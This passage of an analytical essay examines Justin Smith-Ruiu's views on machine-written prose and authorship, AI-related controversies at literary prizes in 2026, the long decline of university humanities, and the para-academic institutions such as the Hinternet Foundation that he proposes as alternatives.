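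None of this shows that a machine can sustain a novel, and imitating Han Kang's style is easier than developing it. No one tested wit specifically, either. But Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) used the same kind of contest in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* and interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which excerpts were the machine's. One had been surprised to find the machine "sometimes kind of funny" and capable of irony. The models in these contests date from 2024, about the time of the butter dialogue, so part of what Smith-Ruiu disliked may have been a chatbot's default style rather than the limit of what the software could do.

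These blind tests applied Smith-Robot's standard almost perfectly, because the readers had only the result to go on. The machine did well by that standard. In interviews after the readers learned which texts were the machine's, one writer called the discovery "deeply distressing", and another said that "you want to always be picking the person".

### "The Serpent in the Grove"

A similar case became public in May 2026, just after the magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. One winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, which the judges had praised for its "lyrical precision" and restrained voice. On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, an American professor who writes about AI, posted that the story looked entirely machine-made and called its success "a Turing Test of sorts" (reproduced in Global Voices, *The serpent in the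 code*, 2026). *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that, of all the winning stories since 2012, Pangram then flagged Nazir's and two others.

Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked Claude, an AI model, about the story's authorship. *Ai writing granta commonwealth prize* (2026) quotes its answer that the story was "almost certainly not" the work of an unaided human. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, and *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize* reports that Rausing conceded "perhaps we never will know". Granta ended its partnership with the prize.

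The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, used no detectors. Its director-general, Farook (2026), says in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation interviewed the regional winners, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and was satisfied that nobody had used AI to write the winning stories. On 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. The foundation had an interest in clearing its own winners, but drafts, unlike a detector's score, are direct evidence of how someone worked.

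Two more prizes have since faced the same problem. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) recounts how the Caine Prize for African Writing spent a month investigating its winner, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, established that he had worked on his story for 27 hours, and let the award stand. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from their longlist, although he denied using AI. All the accused authors were nonwhite, which has raised suspicions of bias. A 2023 study found that many detectors misclassified the English of non-native speakers as machine-written, but most studies of Pangram, a later detector, have not found this.

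The accusers thought it mattered who wrote "The Serpent in the Grove", and so did the foundation, which spent a month finding out. If only the result mattered, there would have been no need to investigate. The story had the same words in June as in May, so readers it had moved in May would have had no new reason to think less of it.

### What a byline promises

Readers can take a name above a story as assurance that the story is good, that it is honestly attributed, and that a person did the work and will answer for it. These assurances usually come together, so there was little reason to distinguish them before machines could write.

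Smith-Robot's standard is sensible for judging quality, but it covers nothing else. The judges did not need Nazir's drafts to decide whether his sentences were good, and a critic who admired a story until a detector flagged it should at least wonder what about the story has become worse.

A writer can use a machine and still be honest about a text's origin. For "Ghosts", published in 2021, Vauhini Vara wrote a single sentence about her sister's death and let GPT-3, an early language model, continue. She then started again repeatedly, each time writing more herself and letting the machine add less, until the account was mostly hers. The typography shows who wrote what. Vara is also the journalist whose article in The Atlantic raised the suspicion against Kundizeza. The two are consistent, because one can welcome machines in literature and object to hiding their use.

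"Ghosts" also casts doubt on Smith-Robot's forecast. Smith admires the piece because its form enacts the recovery of a voice after grief, which readers can see only if they know which words were Vara's. Sheila Heti made "According to Alice", which The New Yorker published in 2023, by asking a chatbot one-sentence questions and steering it after every answer. Knowing this helps a reader see what Heti contributed. If hybrid writing acquires its own critical standards, they will probably include how well the writer used the machine, and a critic who ignores a text's origin cannot judge that. Smith-Robot's prediction about new standards is therefore more persuasive than the claim that only the result counts.

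The Hinternet's practice falls somewhere in between. It admits in general to fooling its readers, as a conjuror does, and regular subscribers have more or less agreed to this, but someone who arrives through a link has not. This matters little when the piece is a comic essay on fast food. It would matter more if the magazine printed a memoir of bereavement, which readers value partly because the events happened to somebody.

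The last promise, that a person did the work and answers for it, matters most for a prize, because a prize honours someone for an achievement. This explains why 27 hours of work counted in Kundizeza's favour, even though they did not improve the story. Scholarship also depends on this promise, because a historian who misquotes a source has to be able to learn of the mistake and correct it. Smith-Ruiu can answer for Smith-Robot's essay even if a machine wrote every word, but he could not then take credit for writing it.

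### Readers and writers

The claim that "only the result matters" appears to contradict the Declaration, which describes the humanities as a practice of self-cultivation that does not exist to produce results. An essay that a student generates in ten seconds might delight its reader but could still be worthless as education.

The best way to reconcile the two positions is to read them as being about different people. Readers want something worth reading, and a magazine serves them well if it provides that, however the text was produced. Writers get something else from writing. One writer whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed contrasted writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking" with writing to publish and make money, and said that AI removes "what writing gives you". Smith-Robot speaks for a magazine and says what matters "to us", while the Declaration is about people forming themselves.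 Smith-Ruiu therefore does not contradict himself if he prints a machine's essay and tells a student not to submit one.

His own experience fits this. La Torre quotes him as saying that he wrote *Bun* "in a mode of uninterrupted and joyous creativity", although many readers failed to understand it. For readers, the serial was only a partial success, but he plainly did not regret writing it.

The division also changes how Smith can criticize scholarly prose. If only the reader's pleasure mattered, the professor with the avatar could train a model on an admired essayist and get an engaging personal voice for about $81. That would satisfy the reader but not the Declaration, which calls for the "cultivation" of a voice. Smith's objection to the article has to be partly that writing it did nothing for the professor.

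But readers and writers are not as separate as the reconciliation requires. Another of the interviewed writers said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side". For them, the writer's presence is part of what they paid for. Smith-Ruiu has reason to take this seriously, since he thinks language exists above all to share feeling. He could answer that a letter needs another mind behind it, while some texts, such as a puzzle or a parody, do not. That rule would be sensible, but it would mean giving up the idea that origin never matters. It would also allow for most of what The Hinternet says it does, because a person who spends days imitating a machine has still done the writing.

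## The decline of the university and the institutions he wants instead

If writing matters because of what it does for the writer, somebody has to teach people to write and give them a reason to do it. Universities used to do this, but Smith-Ruiu thinks they had largely stopped before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In The Hinternet's Declaration, he argues that generative AI was less a new threat to the humanities than "the final, decisive blow". Technological, economic, political and cultural forces, he writes, had already incapacitated the humanism of the universities by the early 2020s.

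If he is right, the humanities would be in nearly as bad a state without AI, and keeping chatbots out of university classrooms would not restore them. In the same passage, he gives AI a milder role, as the shock that made professors start "naming the problem". Such a shock could make people speak up without doing any damage itself.

A year earlier, in *Creative Humanities*, Smith-Ruiu had named a different final blow, calling the second Trump administration's assault on American universities the "coup de grâce". The two blows can hardly both have been final. In both essays, however, he says the university had already lost its purpose, and this is the part of his claim that can be tested against evidence.

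### Administrators, myth-busters and myth-makers

Smith-Ruiu puts most of the blame on administrators, whose main job, he says, is to raise money. He writes in the Declaration that an "enormous portion" of this money comes from corporate partners, but the version Intervention reposted a month later says "a portion", and he gives no figure in either. He says the humanities have survived by imitating business schools, and compares them to hoverflies, which get into beehives by looking like bees.

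His most telling case is a specialist in medieval cosmology in California who had spent decades learning to teach his subject. His university replaced his courses with others on "video-game ethics", which he was welcome to teach. Smith-Ruiu invites readers to guess what deal with Silicon Valley lay behind this, but a dean who saw empty seats in medieval cosmology might have done the same without any corporate money. A course on the ethics of games need not be shallow, either. The loss is serious mainly because it is hard to reverse. A university can probably find someone to teach video-game ethics by next autumn, but once the cosmologist retires it may have nobody who can read his sources or train a successor.

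Smith-Ruiu also partly blames the professors. He calls many of them myth-busters, because they mainly teach students that the humanistic tradition is not what they think it is. Most students arrive knowing nothing about the tradition, so they go "straight from ignorance to contempt". In the 1980s and 1990s, the thinkers who began this practised what the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur called the "hermeneutics of suspicion", which means reading texts for the interests they conceal. Smith-Ruiu thinks they uncovered real truths because they knew the works they attacked thoroughly, whereas their successors were still suspicious of those works but read fewer of them. The successors also helped deans who would like to turn the university into a business school, by telling them that the humanists' own tradition is propaganda for white supremacy, patriarchy and imperialism.

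He names no dean who has used this argument, and at least one round of closures fits it badly. In 2020 Carthage College in Wisconsin announced the end of its majors in classics, philosophy and "great ideas", as Athenaeum Review (2023) recounts. These subjects are not known for contempt of the tradition. One small college doesn't prove much, but the case suggests that respect for the tradition doesn't protect a program from budget cuts.

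Criticism does not always lead to contempt, either. In Defector's *Humanists Have Done Nothing Wrong* (2026), David Hollingshead recalls enjoying *Frankenstein* in an introductory English class, and enjoying it far more once he saw it as a reply to Thomas Malthus on population and Adam Smith on the invisible hand. He read the novel first, which is the order Smith-Ruiu wants. The two may disagree more about how often anyone still teaches that way than about how to teach.

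The myth-makers, who use the tradition to glorify "the West", hope to take over where the myth-busters have failed. Smith-Ruiu thinks they have succeeded in some parts of the United States, notably Florida. He considers them as ignorant of the works they praise as the myth-busters are. He also thinks they win easily, because hardly anyone left on campus could explain why the humanities should not serve patriotic instruction.

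Smith-Ruiu used to blame science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) for the university's decline. In July 2024 he wrote of an "era of STEM imperialism", in which humanists were forced to justify their work in scientific terms. The Declaration withdrew the charge in a parenthesis, because friends in the natural sciences and mathematics had convinced him and his co-authors that the same forces were destroying those fields too.

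This correction improves the argument but weakens the case against the professors. Physicists have not spent forty years teaching contempt for physics. If the pursuit of money and measurable results is damaging physics anyway, it can damage a subject without help from myth-busters, and the professors deserve less of the blame. Smith-Ruiu partly accepts this when he calls the financial forces "vastly more powerful". He has not quite settled the matter, though. The syllabus of his 2026 summer school, in The Hinternet's *Whither the Humanities?*, still lists the question "STEM — allies or aliens?"

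Erec Smith (2026), in *Crisis IS the Humanities*, takes nearly the opposite view. He blames the crisis on professors' own aversion to anything outside their institutions, not on external forces. That may explain why outsiders complain about the humanities, but it doesn't explain why mathematicians also feel bulldozed.

### Degrees and jobs before ChatGPT

Smith-Ruiu doesn't provide data on the decline, but other people's data support his timing. An article hosted by the National Association of Scholars (NAS), a group critical of the academic left, cites American Academy of Arts and Sciences figures showing that English, history, foreign languages, linguistics, classics and philosophy fell from a combined share of nearly 9% of American bachelor's degrees in the early 1990s to 5.4% by 2015. The article also quotes a January 2019 headline saying that colleges had lost 651 foreign-language programmes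 in three years. Academic hiring was collapsing too. In their introduction to *Endgame* (2020), The Chronicle Review's collection on the subject, the editors describe it as a picture of "an unfolding catastrophe".

The decline was therefore well under way years before ChatGPT. Neither the figures, which stop in 2015 or 2020, nor Smith-Ruiu's anecdotes show what AI has added since. The student in Florence, the cosmologist and the young PhDs who wrote on Vedic ritual and now teach "Critical Thinking for Executive Leaders" could all have appeared in an essay from 2019. If AI did complete the decline, the evidence is more likely to be in classrooms, where teachers such as Troy Jollimore find themselves policing machine-written papers.

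One reader of The Hinternet disputed the claim that few humanities majors are left. The reader wrote that their share of American students has fallen sharply, but that higher education has grown so much that there are more of them than there used to be. The figures above partly support this. American colleges awarded about 1.1 million bachelor's degrees a year in the early 1990s and about 1.9 million in 2015, so both percentages come to roughly 100,000 graduates. These subjects have not disappeared, but they have seriously lost standing because the rest of the university grew and they did not.

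In a reply that appears to be his, Smith-Ruiu conceded that "not many" was ambiguous and said that the decline in quality mattered more to him. This fits his idea of the humanities, but it also means that even very bad enrolment figures cannot establish the decline he cares about most.

### The chancellors' report

Four weeks after the Declaration, a committee of ten scholars published *Report on the State of Scholarship in the Humanities* (Boghossian, Appiah and colleagues, 2026). The chancellors of Vanderbilt University and Washington University had asked for the inquiry in August 2025, out of concern over falling support for the humanities and constant complaints about standards. The committee studied philosophy, anthropology, sociology, history, literary studies and music studies. It rejected the blunt complaint that politics has replaced scholarship, but found some signs of trouble in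 every field. In philosophy the problems were largely confined to one subfield. In history, politicised work ran alongside a larger body of sound work. Anthropology was among the worst cases, with a widespread fall in standards and a climate in which scholars suppressed and punished reasonable dissent.

Smith-Ruiu might agree with much of this, but the committee was assessing whether humanists still produce sound scholarship, and with rare exceptions it did not consider enrolments or syllabi. A department could meet that standard and still fail Smith-Ruiu's if it left its students unchanged. The verdict on anthropology is also a little awkward for him, because he tells other humanists to read anthropology, though he presumably means Franz Boas rather than current journals.

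Boghossian and colleagues say that their examples illustrate the problems but do not establish how common they are, so they have little better evidence of prevalence than Smith-Ruiu, who relies on anecdotes. But the committee's conclusion is far more cautious than his. It advises worried administrators to begin with a careful study of the department concerned, by broad-minded experts, and says that nothing in its report warrants a more intrusive step. It also warns against promoting politicised scholarship from the right as a remedy. One of its examples would fit Smith-Ruiu's attack on the myth-makers. Texas A&M University told a philosopher to remove selections from Plato from an introductory course because they violated new rules against courses that "advocate race and gender ideology".

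The report soon drew criticism. Genealogies of Modernity recommended an unfavourable evaluation by Richard Moran alongside Smith-Ruiu's essay. In Defector, Hollingshead defends academic criticism against one part of the complaint that the committee examined, the charge of "jargon-laden nonsense". He discusses a notoriously long sentence about power and structure that the philosopher Judith Butler published in 1997, which people share online every few months as proof that the humanities have failed. He says that its terms have a long history and that its style is normal in continental philosophy. This is a good answer to the charge of nonsense, but it doesn't address the charge of political bias, since a journal can publish meaningful sentences and still turn away authors whose politics its editors dislike.

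The committee did not study interdisciplinary units, so its findings cannot settle the dispute over gender studies that the Declaration started. One reader called its description of the field "misleading at best" and feared that the passage could lend support to transphobia. The board had said it took no position on gender itself. But it criticized scholars in the field for neglecting anthropology without naming any of them, and the complaint is plainly wrong about the field's early texts. Gayle Rubin's "The Traffic in Women" (1975), one of the best known, is in large part a reading of the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on kinship. The board could reply that it meant Rubin's successors, but then it should show what they cite. Smith-Ruiu left the accusation out of the version under his own name.

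### Coffee houses and billions of readers

In the spring of 2025, Smith-Ruiu favoured leaving the university to "head for the hills" and regroup. *Can the Humanities Survive?* (Smith-Ruiu, 2025) compared the European university to the Soviet Union in 1988, and the American one to Iraq in late 2003, with his colleagues still discussing their syllabi under an occupying army.

Scholars have retreated from the university before. In 1660, he writes, people who wanted to see a dolphin dissected, or to discuss whether laws of nature rather than celestial intelligences moved the heavens, did better to go to a coffee house than to a university. He attributes the retreat then and now to the same two causes. Ideas and goods, including coffee and tobacco in the earlier period, had begun to circulate more intensively around the world, and a new information technology had spread, first printing and now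 the internet. The modern bureaucratic university dates only from around the time of the French Revolution. The humanities are much older and can outlive it if it is now dying.

Leibniz, whom Smith-Ruiu knows well, fits the comparison because he turned down a university post and spent his career in the service of princes. But the universities of 1660 were not as dead as the comparison requires. Isaac Newton, who explained the motions of the heavens by laws of nature, arrived at Cambridge in 1661 and was still there when he wrote the *Principia*. Many of the people who talked natural philosophy in coffee houses had also been to university, as Leibniz had. The coffee houses relied on the universities for their educated customers and may not have managed without them.

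A week later, in *The Death of the University*, Smith-Ruiu announced that he would no longer present his academic credentials as valid. He admitted that he didn't know whether this was a protest against the destruction of the university or "participation in the broad historical motion" that was killing it. That same month, Saikat Majumdar (2025) argued in *This is probably the worst time in history to lose faith* that stirring up resentment of universities leaves ordinary people at the mercy of oligarchs, which is a reason to worry about the second possibility. Smith-Ruiu loses little by renouncing his credentials because he already has a career, but a young person without credentials would lose more if the universities closed.

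In the first of these essays, one line about St. John's College, an American college built around the Great Books, drew a surprisingly strong reaction from readers. In *Creative Humanities*, Smith-Ruiu explained that he disliked "Great Book fetishism". He compared some of it to Civil War re-enactment, with students sitting in circles in groves and their phones in cubby-holes. His more serious objection was that such seminars are not "scalable". He argued that a few billion young people live in communities with little interest in the life of the mind, and that if they ever learn to love Plato, they will do it online.

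The plan also relies on machine translation, which some of his correspondents already use. So one of his main hopes for what comes next is the kind of technology that he says finished off university humanism. Machine translation will probably be useful to speakers of Arabic and Hindi long before it is useful to speakers of Karakalpak.

Smith-Ruiu bases his claim that the internet can do this work on the letters he gets from young people. They repeatedly tell him that they started with Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist and commentator, and then went on to what he calls "more refined tastes". But those who never went further have no reason to write to Smith-Ruiu, so the letters don't show what the internet does for most young people who start with Peterson. They do show that some move on, which matters because no seminar would have reached these readers.

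### The Hinternet Foundation

By March 2026 he viewed the seminar rooms more favorably. In the Declaration he counts St. John's and the University of Chicago among the inspirations for a growing number of para-academic institutions, which teach or support humanistic study outside the university and its credit system. Besides his own Hinternet Foundation, he names the Catherine Project, the Brooklyn Institute for Social Research, the Matthew Strother Center for the Examined Life and the School of Radical Attention. Some want to return to basics without technology, while others are eager to experiment. He also cites older models, such as the experimental Black Mountain College in North Carolina and the reading groups that once flourished around the trade unions.

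The Hinternet's first experiment was an essay prize of the kind that academies offered in the Enlightenment. In 2025 it offered $10,000 for the best essay on how technology might secure perpetual peace. Anyone could enter, in any of ten languages, not including Arabic or Hindi. Entrants had to disclose any help from AI, a sensible rule that seems inconsistent with Smith-Robot's later claim in the same magazine that only the result matters. The editors had expected $10,000 to attract attention by itself, and admitted they were a bit surprised when it did not. The Hinternet reported that the judges chose Carlyn Zwarenstein, a science journalist in Toronto who had already published a book about opium, so the prize rewarded a good writer but did not discover an unknown one.

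The foundation's first summer school ran online over three weekends in August 2026. The Hinternet offered 15 free places, funded by a donation. There were no prerequisites, and participants read Petrarch, Kant, Schiller, Ignatius of Loyola and the *Mīmāṃsā Sūtras*, an ancient Indian work on the interpretation of ritual texts. Smith-Ruiu also invited them to record and reflect on how they used language models during the course. The plan was to record the opening lecture of each two-hour session for YouTube and keep the discussion private.

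The school's clearest outcome so far is another course, which Smith-Ruiu was to teach over seven weeks from 1 October to 12 November. Its subjects were the Voynich Manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in a script nobody has deciphered, and the private laboratory near Chicago where people trying to decode the manuscript helped to found modern American cryptography. The Hinternet set the fee at $250, expected to admit 12 to 15 people, and planned to publish a work that the class would write together. The foundation then organised a first "summit" in Paris for 23 November, on writing and art in the age of AI, with Lapham's Quarterly among the participants. This is a lot of activity for a young organisation, but its announcements cannot establish whether the students came out freer than they went in, which is Smith-Ruiu's own measure of success.

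### Money, credits and scholars

Fifteen people paying $250 each bring in $3,750, which would hardly pay one teacher for seven weeks, let alone the guest speakers. Funding another essay prize would take 40 such fees. In the Declaration, Smith-Ruiu asks what might be done for the young scholars who move from one badly paid contract to the next, but courses of this size cannot employ them. The free summer school depended on a donor, although he blames donors for much of what has gone wrong in universities. Black Mountain College, his own precedent, closed in 1957 after 24 years because it had run out of money.

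Scale is also a problem by his own standard. A class of 15 reaches no more people than a seminar at St. John's. The recorded lectures can reach any number of people, but the school planned to turn the cameras off for the discussions, which are the part that most resembles an education.

The new bodies cannot award degrees. Smith-Ruiu thinks this matters less and less, because he sees little connection between course credits and material reward. His best evidence comes from doctoral students who no longer expect academic careers, and he is probably right about them. His claim is much less true of a nineteen-year-old who needs a degree to become a schoolteacher. A para-academic course suits people who already have a degree or don't need one. A schoolteacher who commented beneath the Declaration suspected that the people who most need such courses are too busy working as middle managers. The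 trade-union reading groups are a warning, because Smith-Ruiu himself says they began to fade when higher education expanded after the Second World War, and it seems that many workers, or their children, preferred a university once they could get into one.

The new institutions also depend on the work of the old ones, much as friends who read *Gilgamesh* together rely on Assyriologists. Smith-Ruiu has a university post. Zena Hitz, who founded the Catherine Project, teaches at St. John's, and D. Graham Burnett, who helped start the School of Radical Attention, teaches at Princeton. The summer school's reading list relies heavily on university scholars such as Frances Yates and Jack Goody. Yale holds the Voynich Manuscript and has put it online for anyone to see. If universities stopped training scholars, independent seminars could carry on for a generation with the existing books, but they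 would struggle to produce new ones.

Smith-Ruiu answers that he does not want to replace the universities. Many who wrote the Declaration expect to remain "insider-outsiders", perhaps for the rest of their careers, and they want parallel institutions that can put pressure on universities by "modeling a truer and more beautiful alternative". This aim is much more modest than abandoning the universities, and it answers most of the objections about money and scholars, because a small seminar can set an example without sustaining a profession.

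But an example puts pressure only on people who want to follow it, and by his own account the administrators want money. A dean who replaced medieval cosmology with video-game ethics won't reverse that decision because 15 people read Petrarch online for nothing. Professors are likelier to respond, since they still decide much of what happens in their own classrooms, and some might teach differently after seeing strangers do the reading without grades or credits. The new institutions could therefore influence the myth-busters, whom Smith-Ruiu considers the weaker cause of the decline. To pressure the administrators, they would have to attract enough students or donors for a university to notice the loss.
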